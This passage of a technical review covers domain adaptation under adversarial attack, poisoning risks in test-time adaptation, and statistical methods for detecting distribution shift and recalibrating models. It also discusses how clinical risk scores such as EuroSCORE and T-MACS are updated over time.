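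Developers can avoid the label problem by doing the adversarial training earlier, on a labeled dataset. Awais and colleagues replaced the usual ImageNet network with one trained on attacked ImageNet images, then adapted it in the normal way. They had reason to expect this to fail, because earlier work had preserved robustness by keeping the pretrained features fixed, and adaptation changes them.

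On VisDA, the dataset of renderings and photographs, the alignment method DANN reached 38.2% robust accuracy when it started from a robust network, compared with 0% when it started from a non-robust one. Its clean accuracy was lower with the robust network, at 65.8% instead of 71.3%. Fine-tuning the same robust network on the renderings alone left only 6.6% robust accuracy and 25.7% clean accuracy. Adaptation therefore helped carry robustness over to the target, but it created none when the initial model had none.

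Their own method, Robust Feature Adaptation (RFA), is designed to lose less clean accuracy. It starts from a network trained against weak attacks and uses networks trained against stronger ones as teachers. If a teacher computes similar features for two images, RFA penalises the adapted model for computing dissimilar ones. Adaptation requires no target labels or attacked images. The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent with MDD, another alignment method.

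| Dataset | Ordinary initial model | Robust initial model | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.3 / 1.7 | 80.7 / 67.5 | 84.2 / 74.3 |
| Office-Home | 67.9 / 5.8 | 63.3 / 43.4 | 65.4 / 51.1 |
| VisDA | 72.2 / 4.0 | 67.7 / 39.5 | 72.9 / 47.7 |

Most of RFA's robustness seems to come from its initial model. When Awais and colleagues started it from an ordinary model on VisDA, robust accuracy was only 7.6%, compared with 40.6% from a weakly robust one. With DANN on VisDA, RFA did slightly worse than simply starting from the robust network. RFA also requires a robust pretrained network that suits the task. Such networks exist for ImageNet, but Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues point out that they may not exist for other tasks and take a lot of compute to train.

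### DART and its bound

DART uses the target images themselves. It rests on a version of the Ben-David bound for attacked inputs:

robust target error ≤ source error + max (d + 2λ) + sampling correction

The maximum is over all perturbations of the target images within the budget. For each perturbation, d is the HΔH-divergence between the source and the perturbed target, and λ is the lowest joint error on the two. The source error is measured on unperturbed images, so a model's robustness on the source does not lower the bound.

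As before, λ depends on target labels. It may also be larger than in ordinary adaptation, because one classifier now has to handle the source and the worst perturbed version of the target. To get something they can train against, Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues replace λ with the errors of the model in training. This makes the bound useless as a guarantee, since its right-hand side now includes twice the robust target error that it is supposed to limit. It still suggests what to minimise:

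1. An ordinary adaptation method, such as DANN, trains a model that assigns pseudo-labels to the target images.
2. DART looks for perturbed target images that increase both the divergence from the source and the error against the pseudo-labels.
3. It updates the network to reduce the source error and both of these quantities.
4. Whenever the new model does better on a validation set, it takes over the pseudo-labelling.

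Updating the pseudo-labels can greatly improve robust accuracy. DART reached 98.2% robust accuracy in adapting from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, but only 85.1% when it kept the original pseudo-labels throughout.

The study covered 46 source-target pairs and used a combination of four attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The table shows average clean and robust accuracy in per cent. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ARTUDA and SRoUDA are earlier methods for robust adaptation, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training. The DART results are for the version that leaves source images unaltered.

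| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, source only | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |
| TRADES on pseudo-labelled target | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
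| DART | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |

Undefended DANN had 53.4% robust accuracy on digits, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0% for their undefended models on similar data. But Zhang and colleagues allowed attacks to make much larger changes to the images, up to 0.3 of the pixel range for black-and-white digits, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how large a change was allowed.

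DART clearly beat ARTUDA and SRoUDA. It also beat a much simpler method, TRADES on pseudo-labelled target images, by 5 points on digits and about 2 on PACS and VisDA, but trailed it by a point on Office-Home. Another version of DART, which also attacks the source images, beat TRADES by a point there. Most of the progress therefore came from adversarial training on target images with reasonably good pseudo-labels.

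The DART team did, however, use labelled target images, a fifth of the target data (a tenth for VisDA), to choose settings and to decide when to update the pseudo-labels. Lalou and colleagues found that ordinary adaptation can lose several points when developers must choose settings without such labels, and DART's results might fall in the same way.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*TAROT* (2025) also supports the importance of the initial model and the pseudo-labels. It used larger budgets than many earlier papers. At those budgets, undefended MDD had a robust accuracy of 0.0% on Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA, and RFA, ARTUDA and SRoUDA did very poorly on several tasks. Simply combining a robust initial model with pseudo-labels beat every other method except TAROT.

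*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest figures so far at the 2/255 budget. On Office-Home, its method had 69.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy, compared with 57.8% and 1.4% for DANN. On PACS, it had 86.5% and 77.3%, compared with 81.4% and 11.9% for DANN. Under the same kind of attack, the best versions of DART reached 42.6% robust accuracy on Office-Home and 73.3% on PACS. The two set-ups are probably similar, because DANN scored nearly the same in both studies.

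The datasets have hardly changed, though. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) also used Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA, which mostly test changes in image style or camera, not changes from one hospital to another.

### Malicious inputs during test-time adaptation

An ordinary model classifies each input separately, so an attacker who submits an altered image can affect only the prediction for that image. With test-time adaptation, the images in a batch influence the normalisation statistics and sometimes the weights, so an attacker who contributes to the batch can also affect predictions for other people's images.

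Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that malicious inputs in a test batch can strongly affect an adapted model's predictions on the other images. On ImageNet-C, when 10% of each batch was malicious, Tent's error rate on the other, unaltered images rose from 45% to 75%. An attacker who controlled 5% of the batch could make the model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label in more than 90% of trials, for all six adaptation methods tested.

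This attacker was unusually powerful, with access to the model's current weights and to the other images in the batch. A malicious insider might have both, but an ordinary user of an online service would not. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who knows only the initial model and the answers to their own inputs. The malicious inputs also had to arrive during use, mixed with other users' inputs. The table shows percentage error rates on other users' images under the most damaging attack for each method, when malicious inputs arrived at a steady rate. CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

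| Method | CIFAR-10-C: no attack | CIFAR-10-C: attacked | ImageNet-C: no attack | ImageNet-C: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | not tested | not tested |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the risk. Their conclusion is fair for CoTTA and ROID on CIFAR-10-C, where attacks raised the error rate by less than three points. It is less convincing on ImageNet-C, where the error rate rose by about six points for both methods, and by ten for CoTTA when the malicious inputs came in a burst. Tent remained very vulnerable. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack made Tent perform far worse than a model that never adapted, and EATA also performed slightly worse than that model.

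Defences mostly limit how much any one batch can change the model. Wu and colleagues started from an adversarially trained model, blended the batch statistics with those from training, and used only training statistics in the last few layers. These two changes to the statistics reduced the attack's success by 40–50% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the attack could still succeed with a larger share of malicious inputs. Su and colleagues added safeguards to entropy minimisation one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. Skipping uncertain inputs cut the error rates under their two attacks from 54% and 74% to 46% and 36%. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies lowered them to 24% and 20%, and averaging the weights slowly over time brought both to about 20%. They used the same two attacks throughout, so an attacker who planned for these safeguards might do more damage.

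Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid this particular risk, because no input affects another user's prediction. Other methods are more exposed on a public website, where anyone can submit inputs, than in a hospital that processes only scans from its own machines. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the concern to federated systems, in which many users adapt models and share updates.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

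Adapting a model to a new domain does not by itself make it resistant to attacks. In Awais and colleagues' tests with an ordinary initial model, DANN raised clean accuracy on VisDA from 43.1% to 71.3%, but robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy in a new domain, depending on how strong the attacks are. Starting from models trained against strong attacks lowered clean target accuracy for all six training methods that Awais and colleagues tried. Starting from models trained against very weak attacks raised it on VisDA, from 72.2% to 75.6% with MDD and from 43.1% to 49.0% without adaptation. On Office-31 and Office-Home, the average gains were at most about one point. DART improved both clean and robust accuracy over DANN on three of its four datasets, but it also trained on pseudo-labels. The DART study didn't test a model trained on pseudo-labels without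 attacks, so the gain in clean accuracy may come from the pseudo-labels alone.

Fine-tuning results are also mixed. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on new images could hold steady or rise while resistance to attacks fell, whereas both improved in pathology models. With test-time adaptation, one method can be more robust to attacks and another to distribution change. CoTTA withstood malicious inputs well, but in Press and colleagues' long tests on gradually changing corruptions it became less accurate than an unadapted model. EATA did much better in those tests, but malicious inputs more than doubled its error rate. Developers who expect both attacks and distribution change have to test for each separately.

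## Statistical methods for detecting a change and recalibrating

Developers can't test a model in advance against every possible change, so a hospital using one needs to detect changes during use, identify what kind they are, correct the model and check that the correction helped. Statistical methods exist for each of these steps, and several have proven guarantees. Correcting a model without new labels requires much stronger assumptions than detecting a change, which requires few.

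### Two-sample tests on model outputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. A hospital might compare last month's scans with held-out scans from the source domain. These tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of dimensions, so developers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the model's own predictions as those numbers. It proves that under pure label shift, the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the class frequencies do, provided the predictions separate the classes at least a little.

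The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is often used to compare scores. It calculates the share of scores below every possible cut-off in each set, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 83% of the old scans score below 0.5 and 69% of the new ones do, the statistic is at least 0.14. The test reports a shift if chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed less than, say, 5% of the time. For a model with ten classes, developers can test each class's score at the 0.5% level to keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5%.

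In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of reducing the data. They simulated changes to handwritten digits and small photographs, including added noise, rotations, adversarial inputs and missing classes. The table shows the percentage of shifts that tests at the 5% level detected.

| Data compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 |
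| The model's class probabilities | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Output of a classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The tests detected large shifts much more often than small ones. Applied to the model's probabilities, they detected 82% of large shifts with 100 images, but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, they missed almost half of the small shifts. A department that reads 200 scans a day could notice a badly faulty scanner within a day, but would need seven weeks to collect 10,000 scans.

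A detected change may also be harmless. The tests found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this shift did no noticeable damage. To identify harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old images from new, picked the images it most confidently classified as new, and compared the model's predictions on them with the true labels. This method still needed some labels, but 100 to 1,000 times fewer than there were images.

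Tests on outputs can also miss a disastrous change. In the two-hospital example, the darkness rule is wrong about every scan at the new hospital, but it calls the same share of scans malignant as before. A test on its predictions would miss the change, although a test on the images could detect it. Another drawback is the amount of computation. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that most of these methods go through the entire reference sample again for every new set of data.

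### Testing by betting

A hospital that runs a test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this problem by controlling false alarms over the whole period of use. Many of them work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

1. The developers rank each new case among the reference cases by some score, such as the model's uncertainty, and express the rank as a number u between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.
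2. Before seeing u, they choose a stake ε. They start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiply it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each case.
3. They raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches a threshold c.

With ε = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a rank of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. The hypothesis under test is that the data are exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. While that holds, the expected wealth after each case equals the wealth before it, so the wealth is a martingale. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches c to at most 1/c. A threshold of 100 gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the hospital keeps monitoring.

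If a new scanner pushed every rank to 0.8, the wealth would grow by 30% with each case and pass 100 after 18 cases. A poor choice of ε slows detection but does not cause more false alarms.

The wealth can shrink during a long quiet period, and it then has to recover before it can trigger an alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure reduces this delay by starting a new series of bets with every case and adding up the wealth of all the series. Its guarantee is weaker, because it only ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. With c = 20,000 and 200 scans a day, that is at least 100 days.

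### Estimating prevalence and correcting the scores

Once a test has detected a change, the hospital has to decide what kind it is. Suppose the model flags 80% of malignant tumours and 10% of benign ones at the old hospital, where 10% of tumours are malignant. It flags 17% of all scans there and 31% at the new hospital. If this is label shift, the two rates still hold, so the new prevalence π must satisfy

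0.31 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.21/0.7 = 0.3. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes by solving one equation per class. They prove that the estimates converge to the true frequencies as the samples grow, provided that label shift holds and every class in the target also occurs in the source.

The calculation divides by the difference between the rates at which the model flags malignant and benign tumours, so a weak model gives unreliable estimates. With 100 scans from the new hospital, the 95% margin of error in the example is about 13 percentage points. For a model that flags 30% of malignant tumours and 20% of benign ones, it would be more than 80 points, which makes the estimate useless.

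The new prevalence can then correct the model's scores without any retraining. The developers multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a tumour with a score of 0.30:

- malignant: 0.30 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.90
- benign: 0.70 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.54
- corrected score: 0.90/(0.90 + 0.54) ≈ 0.62

If the score was right at the old hospital and the change is pure label shift, the corrected score is right at the new one.

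### When the same correction does harm

Now suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new scanner makes benign tumours look more suspicious and raises the false-positive rate to about 25.6%. The model again flags 31% of scans, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.256 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31.

| | More cancer | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 30% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 25.6% |
| Scans flagged | 31% | 31% |
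| Prevalence estimated by assuming label shift | 30% | 30% |
| Flagged patients who have cancer | 77% | 26% |

The estimate is now three times too high, and the correction moves the scores in the wrong direction. The new scanner would have this effect if, for example, it made two ninths of benign tumours look exactly like malignant ones. A tumour with a score of 0.30 would then have a 21% chance of being malignant, so its score is already too high, and the correction raises it to 0.62.

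Lipton and colleagues describe a partial check for label shift. The developers reweight the source cases to match the estimated class frequencies, then test whether the reweighted inputs resemble the target inputs. If the new scanner blurs every image, the inputs will not match, and the developers will know that label shift is the wrong explanation. But if two ninths of the benign tumours look exactly like malignant ones, the reweighted source inputs will match the target inputs perfectly, and the check will pass even though label shift is still the wrong explanation.

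They also call their method one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold. RLSbench gives this advice some support, since Garg and colleagues often gained accuracy there from similar corrections even though the appearance of the classes had also changed. The scanner example shows the risk of following it without checking the result against labels.

### Unsupervised recalibration

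In *Unsupervised Recalibration*, Ziegler and Czyż (2019) estimate prevalence using more of the information in the scores. They divide the scores into several ranges, count the target cases in each, and look for the class frequencies that best explain the counts. A penalty keeps the estimate close to the source frequencies when there are few cases. They then correct each score with the formula above.

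Averaging the model's scores is simpler but underestimates the change. Suppose the model gives every flagged tumour a 47% probability of being malignant and every other tumour 2.4%, which are correct at the old hospital. If prevalence rises to 30% at the new hospital, the average score is only 16%. Ziegler and Czyż prove that with two classes, the average is always biased towards the old prevalence.

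The method assumes that the scores within each class have the same distribution in both domains. This assumption is slightly weaker than label shift, because the inputs within a class may change as long as the distribution of their scores does not. If the assumption holds and the score ranges distinguish the classes, the estimated class frequencies converge to the true ones as the number of target cases grows. If the assumption fails, convergence is not guaranteed.

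In the main experiment, a general-purpose image classifier was calibrated on 100 images of beetles and 100 of butterflies, then had to tell the two apart in 57,742 photographs, of which 11% showed beetles. Recalibration raised accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6% on images 200 pixels across and from 82.6% to 89.3% on images 30 pixels across. The second result is only slightly better than the 89% that a classifier would get by always answering "butterfly". The improvement in calibration is more convincing. The part of the error due to miscalibration fell from 0.044 to 0.008 on the smallest images, even though shrinking the images had somewhat violated the assumption.

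Developers can also recalibrate separately for each subgroup, such as the patients of each clinic. Ziegler and Czyż warn against this if the model is already biased with respect to the subgroups. If the model wrongly gives one group high scores, the method treats those scores as evidence of a higher prevalence and raises them further. They also advise against recalibrating university admissions tests by parental income, since this would favour the richer of two applicants with similar results.

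### Temperature scaling

Probabilities can go wrong for reasons other than prevalence. Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data, and temperature scaling is a simple remedy. For two classes, it divides the log-odds of every prediction by a single number T, the temperature. Developers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled source cases kept out of training. A temperature above 1 moves all predictions towards 50%. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the higher predicted probability, so accuracy stays the same.

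Suppose the model is 95% confident about a group of source cases but right about only 85% of them. The log-odds are 2.94 for 95% and 1.73 for 85%, so dividing the model's log-odds by a temperature of 1.7 corrects the predictions. On images from a new scanner, the model is still 95% confident but right only 70% of the time. The log-odds for 70% are 0.85, so the correct temperature would be about 3.5. The source temperature of 1.7 reduces the stated confidence only to 85%, which is still 15 points too high. Source data alone can't reveal this error, because the model makes fewer mistakes there.

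One repair is to fit the temperature on blurred, darkened or otherwise perturbed source images. The model makes more errors on these images, so the fitted temperature rises. But a temperature of 3.5 would make the model underconfident on ordinary scans, where predictions made with 70% confidence would be right 85% of the time. The perturbations must also resemble the real change, and simulated corruption is often a poor substitute for natural change.

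Another repair uses labelled validation data from several domains, such as different hospitals. Developers can choose one temperature that works reasonably well at all of them, or fit one for each hospital and train a small model to predict the right temperature from an image's features. The second method assigns a high temperature to a new hospital's images if they resemble those from a hospital that needed one. It works only if similar-looking images produce similar overconfidence, and it provides no guarantee for a hospital unlike any in the validation data.

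Temperature scaling cannot replace the correction for prevalence, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. It cannot, for example, turn a score of 0.30 into 0.62.

### Adaptive conformal inference

When the kind of change is unknown, a model can still express its uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. It uses labelled calibration cases to determine how unusual a label may be before the set excludes it. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, so it no longer holds when the distribution changes.

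Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to remove that requirement. The method adjusts the sets after every case, using the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the desired rate of misses, αₜ is the rate the method currently aims for, and γ is the size of the adjustments. The last term, errₜ, is 1 if the latest set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.005. The adjustments balance when one set in ten misses.

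The long-run rate of misses approaches α for any sequence of data, even one an adversary has chosen. This guarantee requires weaker assumptions about the change than any other discussed here. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the miss rate after T cases is within 19/T of 10%, so after 1,000 cases it is between 8.1% and 11.9%.

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true label of every case soon after the prediction, but a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy. The method also guarantees the error rate only on average over time, not for any particular patient or group. A model could achieve a 10% error rate on tumours by answering "benign or malignant" nine times out of ten and giving an empty set the tenth time, but a doctor would learn nothing from these answers.

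### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels for the new data, practitioners usually estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model is well calibrated on that data, its average confidence equals its accuracy. However, models are often miscalibrated under distribution shift, and test-time adaptation can make the miscalibration worse.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use confidence more cautiously, to calculate a minimum error rate for a model that keeps changing. Their method builds on a monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas that requires labels. That monitor raises an alarm when the average error since deployment clearly exceeds the source error plus a tolerance, and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Without labels, the average error is unknown, so Schirmer and colleagues replace it with a lower bound:

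error on target ≥ share of uncertain target cases − share of source cases that were uncertain but correct

A scan is uncertain if the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. Suppose that 20% of source scans are uncertain, and that the model still gets some of these right, amounting to 8% of all source scans. If 35% of scans from a new scanner are uncertain, the bound implies that the model gets at least 27% of all scans from that scanner wrong.

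This holds only under the assumption that the share of target cases where the model is uncertain but correct does not exceed the same share on the source plus the share of target cases where the model is confident but wrong. If the new scanner lowers the model's confidence without causing more mistakes, the assumption may fail and the monitor may raise a false alarm. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the assumption holds, but the bound falls far below the true error and the monitor may not raise an alarm. The guarantee limits false alarms when the assumption holds, but it does not ensure that the monitor detects every failure.

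Test-time adaptation changes how confident a model is, so the method resets its threshold after every update by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source cases. Experiments with four adaptation methods allowed a rise in error of five percentage points and a 20% chance of a false alarm. The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely noisy images and detected a harmful shift in portraits from later years. It raised no alarm on unshifted images or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. On gradually worsening images, its bound stayed close to the one computed with labels. Using the model's uncertainty directly as an estimate of its error detected the violation in only one case.

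The monitor also detected a deliberately induced collapse, probably because a collapsed model also fails on the labelled source cases, and those failures affect the threshold. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty varied too little between images, so the alarm failed even under severe shifts. Replacing uncertainty with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype gave tighter bounds. Schirmer and colleagues found that their assumption held in nearly all cases, but checking it required labels, which a hospital relying on this monitor would not have.

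### Adapting only when the bets succeed

Test-time adaptation usually updates a model whether or not the data have changed. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a betting test to control the updates. Its method, POEM, first records the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled source images. At test time, it ranks the entropy of each new prediction among these values and bets on the rank, with a stake learned from earlier ranks.

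The stake also determines the update. POEM calculates a new rank

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u

and adjusts the normalisation layers so that the prediction's entropy moves towards the value at that rank. If nothing has changed, ε stays near zero, Q(u) is nearly equal to u, and the model hardly changes. If the new images make the model too uncertain, ε becomes positive. With ε = 1, an entropy at rank 0.80 gets a target of 0.72, so the update makes the model slightly more confident. With ε = −1, the target is 0.88 and the update makes it less confident. Tent, by contrast, always pushes towards more confidence.

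The table shows accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over 15 corruptions, with images arriving one at a time.

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 31.4 | 51.7 |
| Tent | 25.5 | 62.2 |
| SAR | 36.0 | 64.0 |
| EATA | 38.6 | 64.1 |
| POEM | 38.9 | 67.4 |

POEM clearly performed best on the transformer and about as well as EATA on the ResNet. On unshifted ImageNet images, every method kept roughly the original accuracy, but the methods other than POEM tended to worsen calibration, which POEM changed very little. For longer periods, Bar and colleagues claim only that POEM is comparable to strong existing methods. Their longest CIFAR test had 112,500 images, far fewer than Press and colleagues used to reveal slow collapse.

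The betting test protects against unnecessary updates only when the entropies stay the same. If malignant tumours give less certain predictions than benign ones, a rise in their prevalence changes the entropies and POEM starts adapting, although both classes look the same as before. Bar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with label shift and leave it to future work. Like Tent, POEM would not correct the darkness rule, whose predictions could be equally certain at both hospitals.

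### Adapting to mild shifts and raising an alarm for others

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) present a system that uses labels to separate changes it can handle from changes that need a person. It runs two betting tests. One ranks new cases by their inputs alone, and the other ranks them by the model's errors, which requires the true labels.

When the input test detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate importance weights. It applies these weights to the calibration cases to adjust the model's prediction intervals to the new population. The error test then checks whether the new errors match those expected from the reweighted source cases. If they match, the change is a covariate shift that reweighting can handle, and WATCH raises no alarm. If they do not, WATCH raises an alarm. It suggests concept shift as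 the cause if only the error test detected a change, and a covariate shift too severe for reweighting if both tests did.

In an experiment on data from a medical spending survey, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. An ordinary betting test raised an unnecessary alarm, but their method, WATCH, did not. WATCH also narrowed its intervals while still covering the true value about 90% of the time. On small photographs, it raised an alarm only for a severe change in brightness, not for mild or moderate ones.

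They also compared how many cases WATCH and a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed to detect a concept shift. The latter method tracks how often intervals miss the true value. The middle columns are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two columns are for restarting versions, which raise a false alarm at most once in 20,000 cases on average.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Tracking misses, 1% limit | WATCH, restarting | Tracking misses, restarting |
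|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH was three to five times faster, but among the restarting versions it was clearly faster on only one dataset. Unweighted betting tests detected concept shift about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the weights is avoiding unnecessary alarms.

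The limit on false alarms assumes that the importance weights are exactly right, but WATCH estimates them from data, so an alarm may mean only that the estimates are poor. In early versions of the paper, a central theorem also lacked the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The corrected version adds this condition. Prinster and colleagues explain that it holds automatically for the covariate shifts WATCH tests for, so the omission does not affect the experimental results.

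The diagnosis is less certain when two changes coincide. If a new clinic brings in older patients just as pathologists adopt a new criterion, both tests may detect a change and WATCH would attribute it to the patients' ages. The hospital might then collect more data on older patients and keep using outdated labels for everyone.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

WATCH can recognise a concept shift only because it receives labels. If pathologists change their diagnostic criterion while the scans stay the same, a monitor without labels is no more likely to raise an alarm than if they had kept the old one. If its chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, so is its chance of detecting the new criterion.

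The limit also applies when the inputs do change. The distribution of images is the same whether the cancer rate rises to 30% or a scanner makes two ninths of benign tumours look malignant. Correcting the scores is right in the first case and harmful in the second, and the hospital cannot tell from the images which case it faces.

A few labels can often show whether a change in the model's scores comes from higher prevalence or from the scanner. Before correcting any scores, the hospital could check the biopsy results of 20 flagged patients. About 15 would have cancer if prevalence had risen, and about 5 if the scanner had caused the change. These labels would cost little extra, since flagged patients often have biopsies anyway. However, they would not show whether the model had begun to miss more cancers, so the hospital would also have to follow up some patients the model did not flag.

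## Records of models in use: hospitals and lending

Hospitals record which patients die, and lenders record which borrowers default, so over time both collect the labels needed for a correction. Researchers use these records in two ways. In a study of live deployment, they compare the stored predictions that staff had at the time with what happened. In a replay, they run a model on old records in date order, as if it had been in use. A replay can test several updating policies on the same patients, but nobody acted on the predictions.

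Replays, which test a model on stored data, are more common than records of models in use. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that most studies of how clinical models' performance changes over time use research datasets rather than predictions from models running in hospitals. Some replays are easy to mistake for live deployments because their later data is labelled "prospective".

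### EuroSCORE and calibration drift

EuroSCORE uses a patient's age, sex and illnesses, the state of the heart and the type of operation to estimate the risk of dying soon after heart surgery. Its developers collected their data in eight European countries between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, and released the score in 1999. Surgery and aftercare then improved, but the formula stayed the same. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of a complete national series, reports that hospital mortality among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* also attributes the score's overestimates of risk to better care around the time of the operation.

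Researchers call this growing gap between predicted and observed rates calibration drift. For EuroSCORE it was largely concept shift, because patients with the same recorded characteristics had become less likely to die. Patients may also have become fitter for their age in ways the score did not measure.

This drift also distorts comparisons between hospitals. Suppose EuroSCORE predicts ten deaths among a hospital's patients, but five would now be normal. If eight die, the hospital appears to do better than expected, although it does worse than most.

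EuroSCORE II appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the original. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) warns that by the time such a revision arrives, doctors may already have made wrong decisions and harmed patients. It contrasts EuroSCORE with QRISK, a score for heart attack and stroke whose developers update it every year. Even frequent updates lag behind. If a risk changes steadily over five years and developers fit a model to all five, its predictions suit the middle of that period rather than the end.

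### Four sizes of update

Developers can update a model without replacing it. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, set out the options for T-MACS, a decision aid in live use in Greater Manchester. Their paper is a study plan and has no results. T-MACS estimates the probability of a heart attack in patients with chest pain, and its log-odds are

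Z = −4.766 + 2.058 × sweating + 0.089 × troponin + five other terms

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. For a sweating patient with a troponin result of 10 and none of the other signs, Z is −1.82, which is a probability of 14%. The possible updates, from smallest to largest, are:

1. Intercept. The developers change only the −4.766. Lowering it by 0.69 halves every patient's odds, and this patient's probability falls to 7.5%.
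2. Intercept and slope. They replace Z with a + bZ. With b = 0.8, sweating multiplies the odds by 5.2 instead of 7.8, and every other sign also counts for less.
3. Re-estimated coefficients. They keep the same variables but fit all the numbers again, so sweating can gain importance while troponin loses it.
4. New model. They choose the variables afresh, and perhaps a different type of model.

An intercept update has the same form as the correction for prevalence under label shift, and a slope update rescales predictions as temperature scaling does. But these updates use recorded outcomes, so they match the average prediction to the observed rate whatever caused the change. Neither changes how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope b is positive. If a model has become worse at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, it needs one of the larger updates.

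Larger updates need more data. Reynard and colleagues planned for at least 170 heart attacks, which meant 2,464 patients, or about nine months of patients at the rate they expected to find records. Davis and colleagues (2022) add that complete retraining throws away what the old model had learned, can overfit, and may do no better than recalibration.

A model can also update after every patient. Bayesian dynamic updating adjusts the coefficients slightly with each new outcome and gradually reduces the weight of old cases. Reynard and colleagues plan to test it on T-MACS, but the patients and members of the public who advised them wanted human oversight at first. The researchers therefore plan to simulate a first year with an update and a meeting every three months.

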